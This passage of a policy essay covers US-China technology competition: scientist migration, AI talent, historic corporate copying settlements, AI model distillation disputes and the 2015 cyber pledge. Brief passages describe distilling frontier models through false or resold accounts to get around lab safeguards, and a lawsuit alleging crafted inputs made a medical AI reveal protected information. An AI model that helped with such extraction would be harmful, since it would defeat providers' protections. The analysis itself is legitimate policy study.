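*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to track when Chinese-origin scientists moved back to China. By 2018, junior scientists were already returning at four to five times the 2005–2010 rate, and experienced ones at three to four times. By 2021, both groups were returning at five to six times the 2005–2010 rate, except in the life sciences. The rise began long before the China Initiative, and the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the later increase the initiative caused. China was also offering returning scientists money, status and good students. Those who went back were a very small share of all Chinese-origin scientists in the United States.

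The same researchers surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists at American universities. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not random and probably overstates the fear. Having thought about leaving also doesn't mean a scientist will leave, and 89 percent still wanted to contribute to American science.

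The drop in new arrivals may matter more than departures. Flynn and colleagues estimated that Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral program between 2016 and 2019, before Covid closed the borders. Fortune (2024), which covered their work, reported that neither country gained a clear scientific advantage from the tensions.

### AI researchers

American AI depends heavily on people who grew up in China. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank, tracked researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as a sample of roughly the top fifth of the field.

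| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

In 2022, even at American institutions, more researchers had first degrees from China (38 percent) than from the United States (37 percent). If employers screened by origin, many of those with Chinese degrees would fall under suspicion.

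Some scientists did return to China during the initiative. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision center at UCLA, left for Peking University, and a widely shared Chinese article sarcastically thanked Donald Trump. He seems to have been an exception. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. China has gained more from people who never left. A Stanford study of DeepSeek's roughly 200 authors found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. Harassing Chinese researchers in California would therefore do little to slow DeepSeek, and might lead some of them to join it.

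American AI companies have tightened security anyway. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI were vetting staff more closely, and in 2025 that OpenAI had restricted who could see or discuss its most sensitive projects and added fingerprint checks. Officially, these measures apply to all staff. Federal policy has been less consistent. In May 2025 the State Department promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but in August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome.

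Public hostility can also drive away a company's staff. After Anthropic described China as an adversarial nation in September 2025, one of its researchers, Yao Shunyu, left for Google DeepMind and wrote that such statements accounted for about 40 percent of his decision. Because he went to another American laboratory, the United States lost far less than it did with Qian.

The insider risk is real, as the conviction of the Google engineer Linwei Ding showed. But what Ding did with files gave him away, and the same was true of Wen Ho Lee. In 1994 the government had credible information that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, yet nobody examined his computer, where the downloads would have been easy to find. A system that flags unusual copying would catch either man, and would work equally well wherever an employee came from.

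Lohn, who warned Congress's China commission about AI theft in April 2026, also advised admitting more foreign students and making the United States more welcoming, partly to undercut Chinese recruitment. He said China recruits through both rewards, such as the Thousand Talents program, and coercion, such as Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to force people back to China. The rewards are well documented, but he named no AI researcher targeted by Fox Hunt, and Olsen's account of it concerns dissidents and other Chinese nationals whom Beijing wanted returned.

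Beijing also fears losing people. It has advised AI leaders not to visit the United States, barred two Manus founders from leaving China, and reportedly restricted ordinary staff's travel. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company held their passports. Such limits may protect secrets, but they also make moving home riskier for the Chinese researchers in America whom Beijing is trying to recruit, since they can't be sure they could leave again.

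## How have companies settled copying disputes?

In the best-known company disputes, the accused usually paid the accuser and both went on competing. Fujitsu paid IBM $833 million for its software and won the right to study later versions in a supervised facility. SMIC gave its Taiwanese rival TSMC about $335 million and 8 percent of its shares. The American memory maker Micron settled with both companies it had accused, but by then a US export ban had crippled one of them, Fujian Jinhua. A judge later acquitted Fujian Jinhua. American and Chinese AI developers could not easily reach such deals, because they have no court that both must obey, little shared business to protect and no good way to check what a model was trained on.

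### IBM and Hitachi

By 1981 Hitachi had copies of ten of the 27 secret workbooks describing IBM's next mainframe computers. IBM found out through Maxwell Paley, an American consultant who had worked there for 21 years. Paley offered a Hitachi engineer, Kenji Hayashi, a legitimate study of the machines. Hayashi declined and listed the volumes he already had, and Paley phoned a friend at IBM. This account comes from *The Japanese Conspiracy* (Bentley, 1989), in which a congresswoman reads to the House from a book openly hostile to Japan, though *Time*'s report agrees with it on the main facts.

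IBM considered suing Hitachi, but it wanted publicity, and a lawsuit could have dragged on for years and ended in a confidential settlement. It went instead to the FBI, which was already running a fake consulting firm near San Jose to catch dealers in stolen electronics. For seven months, undercover agents sold Hitachi's buyers documents and parts that IBM supplied, while reminding them on tape that the trade was illegal. Hitachi had paid $622,000 when the FBI made its arrests in June 1982, according to Time's *Hitachi pleads guilty*.

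Hitachi pleaded guilty in February 1983 to conspiring to transport stolen secrets, and the judge fined it $10,000. A Hitachi official linked the plea to talks on IBM's civil suit, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hitachi says IBM issue may be met out of court*. That fall Hitachi agreed to return IBM's material, to name everyone who had offered it IBM secrets, and, for five years, to let IBM inspect its new data-processing products before release. The inspections probably hurt Hitachi far more than the fine, because they showed IBM what a competitor was about to sell.

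Japanese newspapers treated the affair as an American trap and called it the "IBM industrial espionage" case. Hitachi's sales rose in the following months, and the US Social Security Administration bought two of its mainframes for $7 million. Despite anger in Japan, Hitachi settled within about 15 months of the arrests.

### Fujitsu's supervised access to IBM software

IBM's complaint against Fujitsu was harder to judge. Fujitsu sold mainframes that ran the same programs as IBM's, so its operating system had to behave like IBM's. In October 1982 IBM accused Fujitsu of copying. Fujitsu answered that it had written its own system and that any IBM material it had used was in the public domain. This defense was at least partly plausible, because IBM did not register copyright in its operating systems until 1978, two years after Fujitsu shipped the first version of its own system.

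*The Use of Arbitration in Copyright Disputes* (Stork, 1987) explains why the companies avoided a trial. No American court had yet held that copyright covered operating systems. Japanese law protected software less, and Japanese officials were considering compulsory licenses. IBM had also just emerged from a 13-year antitrust case and might have faced another if a lawsuit had eliminated one of its two main rivals.

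In July 1983 Fujitsu agreed, without admitting fault, to pay IBM for past and future use of certain programs. The contract did not specify which IBM material Fujitsu could use, and the companies were soon quarreling again. But it required them to accept binding arbitration, which IBM invoked in 1985. IBM chose John Jones, a retired railroad executive who knew computers, as one arbitrator, and Fujitsu chose Robert Mnookin, a Stanford law professor, as the other. The early sessions looked like a trial, with up to ten lawyers on each side, and made little progress. The companies then sent fewer people, and in February 1987 they gave the arbitrators the power to impose a license.

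Jones and Mnookin decided not to analyze each of the hundreds of disputed programs. Their order of September 1987 made no finding of improper conduct by Fujitsu, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. It set up a procedure for the future, which Tech Monitor described when the facility opened in Japan:

1. Fujitsu asks for particular manuals and source code, the program text that IBM's engineers wrote, and IBM delivers them to the facility. IBM has to supply only programs already on general release.
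2. A few Fujitsu employees who do no other software development read the material inside.
3. They write on survey sheets only what a program does from the outside, such as the form in which another program must ask it to open a file. They may not record how IBM's code does the work.
4. A neutral staff under an independent administrator checks the sheets before they leave.
5. Fujitsu's programmers write their own software from the approved sheets, and IBM cannot sue over anything on them.
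6. Fujitsu pays between $25.7 million and $51.3 million a year, depending on how much it uses the facility.

IBM had the right to set up a similar facility for Fujitsu's software but said it had no plans to. The arbitrators could penalize either company for breaking the rules, and they kept authority over new disputes until November 2002. *The IBM–Fujitsu Arbitration* (Bühring-Uhle, 1991) points out that Americans and Japanese did not necessarily agree on how intellectual property relates to free competition. The procedure worked around any such disagreement because the companies had to agree only on what information could leave a facility.

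The $833 million Fujitsu paid IBM covered existing programs and was separate from the annual fee. Fujitsu had already paid about $471 million of it by 1987, but Tech Monitor learned of the payments only when the arbitrators announced the total in 1988. Tech Monitor called Fujitsu the runaway winner because European customers had liked its software and worried only about IBM's lawyers. Analysts quoted in Time's *Intellectual Property* were divided, and some saw a victory for IBM. I think both companies did well, since IBM collected a great deal of money on a claim it might have lost in court, and Fujitsu could tell its customers that the software was safe to buy. The settlement came too late to save Fujitsu's partnership with Siemens, which had stopped selling Fujitsu's operating system in 1986 under pressure from IBM.

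Few other companies followed the example. The head of an American software trade group called it "unthinkable" that Japanese companies should see IBM source code when American ones could not. NEC, which had sued Epson over computers compatible with its own, said it would not sell clone makers access in the same way, Tech Monitor reported. Stork had expected this, because in most copying disputes the companies are not both large enough to survive losing, and no earlier contract commits them to arbitrate.

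### TSMC and SMIC

TSMC sued SMIC in December 2003, and the two settled in early 2005. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million in installments, and the companies licensed their patents to each other for six years. SMIC also had to leave some of its technical material with an outside party until the end of 2006, as a check on its compliance.

In August 2006 TSMC sued again in California, alleging that SMIC was still using its secrets in what were then the more advanced chips, those of 0.13 microns and smaller. In its complaint, TSMC accused SMIC of copying documents "even typographical error for typographical error" (LexisNexis, *TSMC v. SMIC*). *SMIC Not Defrauded In TSMC Deal Dispute* (Coe, 2009) reports that a judge rejected SMIC's argument that TSMC had tricked it into the 2005 deal. SMIC also sued TSMC in Beijing and lost.

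On November 3, 2009, the California jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims. TSMC was seeking about $1 billion and a ban on American sales of the disputed wafers, according to the government-run news site Taiwan Today. Seven days later the companies settled. SMIC dropped its Beijing appeal and accepted a judgment against itself, which made the terms easier for TSMC to enforce. TSMC (2009) announced that SMIC would pay $200 million on top of the $135 million it had already paid. SMIC (2009) said it would pay in installments through the end of 2013 and give TSMC new shares worth about 8 percent of the company, with an option to buy roughly 2 percent more.

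TSMC thus became a part-owner of a rival it had accused of spying. According to *Chip Makers Reach Another Court Settlement*, a report carried by China's patent office (CNIPA), TSMC could not use its shares to elect directors and could vote only in favor of what SMIC's board recommended. The deal also ended the 2005 patent licenses, according to IndustryWeek's *China's Top Chip Maker to Pay $200 Million to TSMC* (2009).

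SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, resigned as chief executive on the day of the settlement. The company could afford the cash, since it had sales of about $1.1 billion in 2009 and four years to pay, and its sales had nearly doubled by 2013. But it fell further behind TSMC technically, from roughly two years with 90-nanometer chips in the mid-2000s to about four years when it began making 28-nanometer chips in 2015. Losing the use of TSMC's methods may have contributed, but so did the financial crisis and years of fighting on SMIC's board. An analyst quoted by AFP in *China chip maker to pay $200 mln to settle TSMC claims* (2009) thought TSMC cared more about securing its lead than about the money.

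### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

In 2016 Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company, hired the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to develop DRAM, the main working memory in computers and phones. UMC recruited engineers from Micron's Taiwanese operation, and some of them brought Micron's files with them. Micron sued both companies in California in December 2017. The two companies sued Micron in China, where a court temporarily stopped it from selling some products.

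| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | The US Commerce Department puts Jinhua on the Entity List, which cuts off American supplies |
| November 1, 2018 | The Justice Department announces charges against Jinhua, UMC and three former Micron employees |
| October 2020 | UMC pleads guilty to one count and accepts a $60 million fine |
| November 2021 | Micron and UMC settle, and UMC pays an undisclosed sum |
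| December 2023 | Micron and Jinhua settle on undisclosed terms |
| February 27, 2024 | A federal judge in San Francisco acquits Jinhua |

The export ban hurt Jinhua long before the verdict. Jinhua's $6 billion plant was within months of full production in 2018, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News. The ban blocked its purchases of chipmaking equipment, and American and European suppliers and engineers left. More than five years later, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, as South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reported. UMC's guilty plea still stands, so someone did take Micron's secrets.

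Commerce kept Jinhua on the list after the acquittal, as the law allowed. Its stated reason in 2018, as quoted by Global Times, was "a significant risk" of activities contrary to American national security. A court's finding of no theft does not refute that prediction. Commerce had also argued in 2018 that Jinhua's output would threaten American suppliers of memory for military systems, which would be a concern even if Jinhua had stolen nothing. The ban did not keep China out of DRAM production for long, since another Chinese company, CXMT, began making the chips in 2019.

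Micron probably had commercial reasons to settle with Jinhua. In May 2023 China had barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips, and Micron was trying to repair its position there. Jinhua could end a lawsuit by settling, but it could not get its equipment suppliers back, because that depended on the US Commerce Department.

### Could AI developers settle the same way?

SMIC settled within a week of the verdict because an American judge could have shut it out of a market that brought in more than half of its sales. Hitachi and UMC also had American customers to lose, and Fujitsu had signed a contract to obey the arbitrators. Most of the accused AI companies are less exposed. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, told *The New York Times* that much of the conduct happens outside the United States and would be very hard to address in an American court, according to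 *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a notice from her law firm, Beck Reed Riden. Alibaba has American customers and shareholders, so a judgment could hurt it, but DeepSeek gives its model weights away and probably owns little that an American court could seize.

An arbitration award could be easier to enforce in China than an American court judgment. Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments, but they are supposed to honor foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention, a treaty China joined in 1987. However, a company must first agree to arbitrate, and one that opened accounts under false names has not signed an agreement in its own name.

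American labs also have a reason to avoid a ruling. The law on distillation is as unsettled as software copyright was in 1982, and a ruling that learning from someone else's text is theft would help the authors and publishers suing the same labs. China's Ministry of Commerce and Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, already accuse Washington of a double standard.

Leading American and Chinese AI developers also do little business together. The American developers refuse to sell to China, so they have no customers there to keep. Prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But Chinese companies have already published those weights, so they can't offer them as part of a bargain. Beijing's accusation that American firms train on Chinese models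 (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026) might do more to help a settlement, because companies with claims against each other can make a trade, as TSMC and SMIC did when they exchanged patent licenses in 2005.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may show how a stake in the American market can deter copying. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is missing from the American agencies' list of six offenders, and TikTok gave it far more to lose in the United States than DeepSeek had. However, *The Verge* reported in December 2023 that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models while developing its own, and OpenAI suspended its account. ByteDance replied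 that it had removed the material from its training data around the middle of that year.

Checking compliance would be the hardest part. IBM could look for its own designs in Hitachi's finished machines, but a finished AI model is weaker evidence of copying. A model that calls itself Claude may have been distilled from Claude, or it may have been trained on web pages that quote Claude. An auditor would need the training data, and the developer could withhold the incriminating part.

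Fujitsu's facility also depended on IBM's ability to reveal what its software did while hiding how it worked. That separation doesn't protect a language model, because a copier wants the model's behavior itself and can use each good answer to train a copy. A neutral administrator could limit the number of answers or their subjects, but the answers it released would still be useful to the copier.

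A license would also have to cost much more than customers pay now. If the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens of output each, that output would have cost about $430,000 at the list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is less than 1 percent of the most that Fujitsu could owe in a single year for reading IBM's interfaces. A developer selling the right to train on its model's answers would have to charge for the competition it was creating, and the US government would probably object at any price. No American developer appears to have sold a Chinese rival such a license.

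### What AI companies have done instead

American labs have mostly defended themselves together. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three labs began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to share information about attempts to distill their models. The Forum had announced an agreement on sharing information about threats in March 2025, so the labs could use an existing channel. Each lab needs information from the others to see a campaign that moves from one provider to another.

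Copying seems to have moved from one company's models to another's this fall. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported on September 30 that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. A month later, reports alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). If that is true, Anthropic's safeguards protected its own models but shifted the copying to OpenAI's.

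The labs have taken their complaints to Washington more readily than to court. Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba became public through a letter that Reuters had seen. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry expert responded by accusing Anthropic of using litigation to protect a monopoly, but the article mentions no lawsuit against Alibaba. A government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a judge, as happened to Jinhua, but a lab that relies on the government gives up the choice of when to settle.

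An early lawsuit over extracting data from a model was against a Canadian company, not a Chinese one. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, an American company that makes an AI tool for doctors, sued Pathway Medical. According to a legal commentary from Rutgers, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used crafted inputs to make OpenEvidence's system reveal protected information, and called this trade-secret theft and breach of contract. A win for OpenEvidence would not settle whether distillation is theft, because distillation uses a model's ordinary answers, which are harder to describe as secret than its hidden instructions.

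American labs copy one another too. Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, according to rokosbas in *AI's Copyright Boomerang*. Because xAI is within reach of American courts, OpenAI could seek a ruling on distillation against it far more easily than against a company in Hangzhou.

A settlement would also have to close a gap in technical defenses. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that labs may be able to stop direct copying fairly easily, but that developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. The person who asked the questions may be an ordinary paying customer whose account gives the lab no reason for suspicion. A model's answers go out through millions of accounts, whereas IBM's arbitrators could control what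 left one building in Japan.

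## Can rival governments agree to stop stealing?

In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack each other's companies for commercial gain. Break-ins by China-based groups had already been falling for more than a year, and by late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise. The threat of sanctions probably changed Chinese hackers' behavior more than the promise did. The same wording applied to AI would cover state hackers who steal model weights for a Chinese company, but it would not cover most distillation.

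### The pressure before the pledge

American officials had discussed Chinese hacking for years before the public heard much about it. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published *APT1*, a report that traced break-ins at 141 organizations to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai. Mandiant had watched the intruders connect to their own servers 1,905 times, and in 97 percent of cases they used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. That doesn't identify the intruders, but the heads of both congressional intelligence committees said the findings matched what they had seen. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called such accusations irresponsible and unprofessional.

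President Obama planned to raise the matter with Xi Jinping at a summit in California that June. Just before the summit, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents on American spying. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of Chinese hacking by FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, concludes that the leaks weakened Washington's bargaining position.

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of the Chinese military's Unit 61398 on 31 counts, the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with cyber espionage against U.S. companies. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists six victims: Westinghouse, SolarWorld, U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and the steelworkers' union. One officer allegedly took pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was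 building four reactors in China. Another allegedly took thousands of files from SolarWorld, including its lawyers' advice on a trade case against Chinese competitors. Much of what the officers allegedly took was therefore bargaining information, not technology. None of them has stood trial, so these remain accusations. China suspended a working group on hacking that the two governments had set up the year before.

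The threat that seems to have mattered most came in 2015. In April Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of foreigners who profit from stolen trade secrets, and by late August newspapers reported that officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington in September. His envoy Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's police and courts, arrived on September 9 for four days of meetings, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* records that on September 16 Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop." *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper by Segal and Laskai, concludes that Beijing sent Meng to prevent sanctions from spoiling the visit.

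### What the two governments promised

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), dated September 25, states that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the same wording, so the two governments at least agreed on the text.

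The pledge bound only governments, so a company that hacked a rival did not break it unless officials knowingly helped. It covered theft by computer but not theft through a bribed employee, and it did not restrict ordinary spying. A few months earlier, the US government had found that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken records on more than 20 million people from its personnel office. Stealing those records to identify or recruit spies would not have broken the pledge.

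The two governments also set up a hotline and agreed that senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether either side had kept the promise.

In The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and that he would still use sanctions if necessary. According to Obama, Xi told him that he couldn't guarantee the behavior of every one of 1.3 billion people. Xi said publicly that China opposed the theft of commercial secrets and that Washington should raise its concerns through existing channels. He didn't admit to any Chinese theft, and the pledge didn't require him to, which probably made it easier to sign.

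### How far the hacking fell

FireEye published the best-known count of suspected Chinese break-ins in June 2016. It reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, using evidence from its investigations and its customers' security products. It found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organizations and the rest in 25 other countries. The number of break-ins active in a given month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) described this as a 90 percent drop in two years.

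The real drop was probably smaller. The monthly figures add up to far more than 262, so a long break-in must count in every month it lasted. Companies that threw intruders out sooner would therefore have lowered the monthly counts even if hackers were breaking in just as often. Victims took a median of 146 days to discover a break-in in 2015, according to Mandiant, so the figures for the last months are also incomplete. FireEye could also see only its customers' networks. Still, no plausible correction would eliminate the fall from 60 to under ten.

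The hacking continued after the pledge. FireEye saw 13 groups break into American, European and Japanese companies. In April and May 2016, three groups entered four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group entered an American technology company and packaged files on navigation software that could have military or commercial uses.

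Two years later, American officials drew different conclusions from similar evidence. A March 2018 presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) stated that China still conducted and supported theft from American companies' networks, and used this as one of several grounds for tariffs. In July, *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), a report by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, found continuing Chinese activity "at lower volumes" than before the pledge. Most detected operations against private industry targeted defense contractors with security clearances or technology firms that served government and private networks, and China could describe much of that as ordinary spying. *Careful what you wish for*, an April 2018 commentary in the Australian publication The Strategist, found little evidence of hacking that obviously broke the pledge's terms.

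In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement" and described a resurgence over the previous year, Bloomberg reported. The same day, he also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* Both statements can be true if hacking fell steeply until 2016 or 2017 and then partly rebounded.

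### What explains the fall

The pledge can't have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, but it may have added to it. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, and *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua 2017), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compared several sets of data and concluded that the pledge sped up a change already under way. Chua also says China arrested hackers at Washington's request in the week after the agreement. *The Washington Post*, which broke that story, dated the arrests to a week or two before Xi's visit, when China still faced the threat of sanctions. The arrests are therefore better evidence that the threat worked than that the pledge did.

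American analysts most often attribute the decline to China's military reorganization, but the timing is a problem for this explanation too. The Strategic Support Force, which brought the army's hackers under one command, was created on December 31, 2015, about 18 months after the decline began. However, Xi had started tightening control earlier, and he took personal charge of internet security policy in February 2014. Commanders who expected a reorganization may have dropped work that Beijing hadn't ordered.

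Xi's anti-corruption drive could have had the same effect. The Strategist suggests that some army hackers were moonlighting for companies, and that senior leaders may not have known how much hacking was going on. Consistent with this, the 2014 indictment alleges that Unit 61398 assigned an officer to do programming for a state-owned steel company, including building a "secret" database of information on the industry. If commanders were renting out their staff, a campaign against corruption gave them a good reason to stop.

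The most worrying possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. Segal and Laskai describe commercial spying moving from conspicuous army units to more skilled hackers under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Break-in counts also became less informative, because the group APT10 broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems, and one such break-in could open the networks of many customers. But FireEye found no coordinated change in methods. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them, while another used the same tools against chemical companies for two years.

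FireEye credits Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, though it had an interest in crediting exposure because its own subsidiary had done much of it. American pressure fits the timing best, since the decline began within weeks of the indictment. The FBI poster of its officers' names and photographs also gave Beijing a new reason to discipline careless or corrupt units. The explanations may therefore partly overlap, with exposure making Beijing want fewer and quieter hackers. Nobody outside the two governments knows how many fewer hackers there were or how much quieter they became.

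### Why the promise weakened

The two governments never agreed on a definition of what they had banned. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on the thief's intent, which hackers don't disclose. A stolen design for a navigation system could go to the air force, to a state-owned manufacturer, or to both. Even Americans used more than one definition. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* points out that readers misjudged the 2018 counterintelligence report partly because of this. The report used a definition from an American statute, under which stealing a trade secret counts as economic espionage regardless of who benefits. The pledge was much narrower, so a theft could count as economic espionage in the report without violating the pledge.

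Each side could check the other's compliance only through its own spies or private companies' data. Publishing the best evidence would have shown China how the Americans got it. The dialogue met three times by the end of 2016, and Trump administration and Chinese officials reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017, but neither the dialogue nor the 2017 talks could rule on an alleged breach.

Some of the hacking resumed before the tariffs of 2018, although the trade dispute is often blamed for its return. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with break-ins at Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble that had continued until May 2017, and New Zealand learned of the APT10 campaign early that year. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have seen little to gain from keeping its word as tariffs rose and Washington blocked Chinese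 investment. The dispute better explains why nobody repaired the pledge. Hacking was the fourth complaint in the memorandum that ordered the tariffs, after China's investment and licensing policies, so China could not have avoided the tariffs by stopping the hacking alone.

The pledge had some lasting effect, as China made similar commitments to Britain, Australia, Canada, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. When New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, blamed China for the APT10 campaign, its *Cyber campaign attributed to China* cited China's own APEC commitment of November 2016 against it. A government that can accuse China of breaking its own commitment has a slightly stronger case, but it still has to find a penalty.

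### China's account

China has never accepted that it did what the pledge forbade. Its officials describe the country as a major victim of hacking, and in a 2010 paper the government said China had about 30 percent of the computers infected by the Conficker virus. But being a victim of hacking doesn't rule out hacking others, for China or for the United States.

The Snowden documents gave China a better argument. They revealed vast American spying, including an NSA operation that broke into the servers of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which was reported in March 2014. On the day of the indictment, the state-run *Global Times* wrote that Snowden's disclosures had shown American "hypocrisy and arrogance." American officials answered that they spy for security and do not pass secrets to American companies, a position Obama repeated beside Xi in 2015.

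That distinction is real, but it favors the country with the leading companies, which loses little by giving up commercial espionage and would lose a great deal by giving up the other kind. Chinese leaders accepted it several times anyway, and nobody forced them to repeat it to Australia. China has since used the distinction against the United States. In December 2024, its internet emergency center accused an American intelligence agency of hacking two unnamed Chinese technology companies to steal trade secrets. If the accusation is true, Washington could say it was looking for military technology, and Beijing would have as much trouble disproving that as Washington has had with China.

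### Would a pledge on AI work?

The 2015 wording already covers some kinds of AI theft.

| Act | Would the 2015 wording cover it? |
|---|---|
| State hackers copy a lab's model weights for a Chinese company | Yes |
| State hackers copy the same weights for the Chinese military | No, that is ordinary spying |
| A company's own hackers copy them | Only if the government knowingly helps |
| An agent bribes an engineer to carry them out | Probably not, since nobody hacked anything |
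| A company distills the model through false accounts | Only if that counts as theft and the government knowingly helps |

Commercial and military purposes are hard to separate for navigation software and almost impossible to separate for a frontier model. The same model can write software for a bank and find flaws in a power grid's computers. In April 2026, Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. That month, Lohn told the US commission on China that Beijing would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. The rule that Washington drew up would arguably allow that theft.

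Distillation fits the wording of the 2015 text even less well. The copier is usually a company that pays for access to the model, and although American agencies say Beijing is aware of the copying, awareness falls short of knowing support. China also doesn't regard distillation in itself as theft, so it could sign the same text again without changing anything its companies do.

A less famous promise from the same summit comes closer. China's outcome list and a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2015), on economic relations, both state that "states and companies" should not use "illegal methods" to gain commercial benefit from technology. The clause covers companies and isn't limited to hacking. But "illegal" leaves open whose law applies, and American law on distillation is unclear.

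A workable pledge would therefore have to explicitly prohibit opening accounts under false names, returning after a ban, and reselling access in countries where the provider doesn't offer it. Each government would promise to act against its own companies when the other reported them. Statements by Chinese officials in Chengdu in July 2026 left a small opening for such a pledge. Washington has put more effort into measures it can take alone, such as sanctions bills and advice on detection. Lohn's recommendations to the commission were also unilateral. He recalled the optimism of 2015 and said he hears less of it now.

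China would want something in return, perhaps a promise that American companies will respect the licenses on Chinese open-weight models. Xi would find it harder to use his old excuse, because Washington has accused six companies by name and Chinese regulators already require AI developers to register their public chatbots. Beijing could easily stop most of the theft if it wanted to.

Compliance would be easier to check than in 2015 in one respect, because American labs run the service that the copiers use. The labs could report suspicious accounts and see whether they disappeared. But if the number of suspicious accounts fell, it would be unclear, as with FireEye's count, whether the copiers had stopped or found a better-hidden route.

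China pledged to stop commercial hacking in 2015, when Washington had a specific penalty ready, Beijing wanted to protect a summit, and the demand was narrow enough to meet without admitting anything. Sanctions, like a court judgment, would threaten Alibaba more than DeepSeek. But even a pledge that lasted only as long as the 2015 one could be worth having. Commercial hacking stayed low for perhaps two years, and Chinese models trail American ones by four to seven months, so two years of reduced copying would cover several generations of models.

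## Can safety cooperation continue between accuser and accused?

Safety cooperation can sometimes continue after accusations of theft. In December 1962, an American official publicly described the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt them. This was about a decade after the atomic spy trials and two months after the Cuban missile crisis. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories, however, stopped in 1999 after a committee of Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs. When both sides wanted to resume a few years later, they could not agree on one sentence about the past. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains such differences mainly by how complex the technology is and how well the scientists already know one another. His theory explains fairly well how cooperation begins, but less well why it stops.

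### Telling Moscow about the locks

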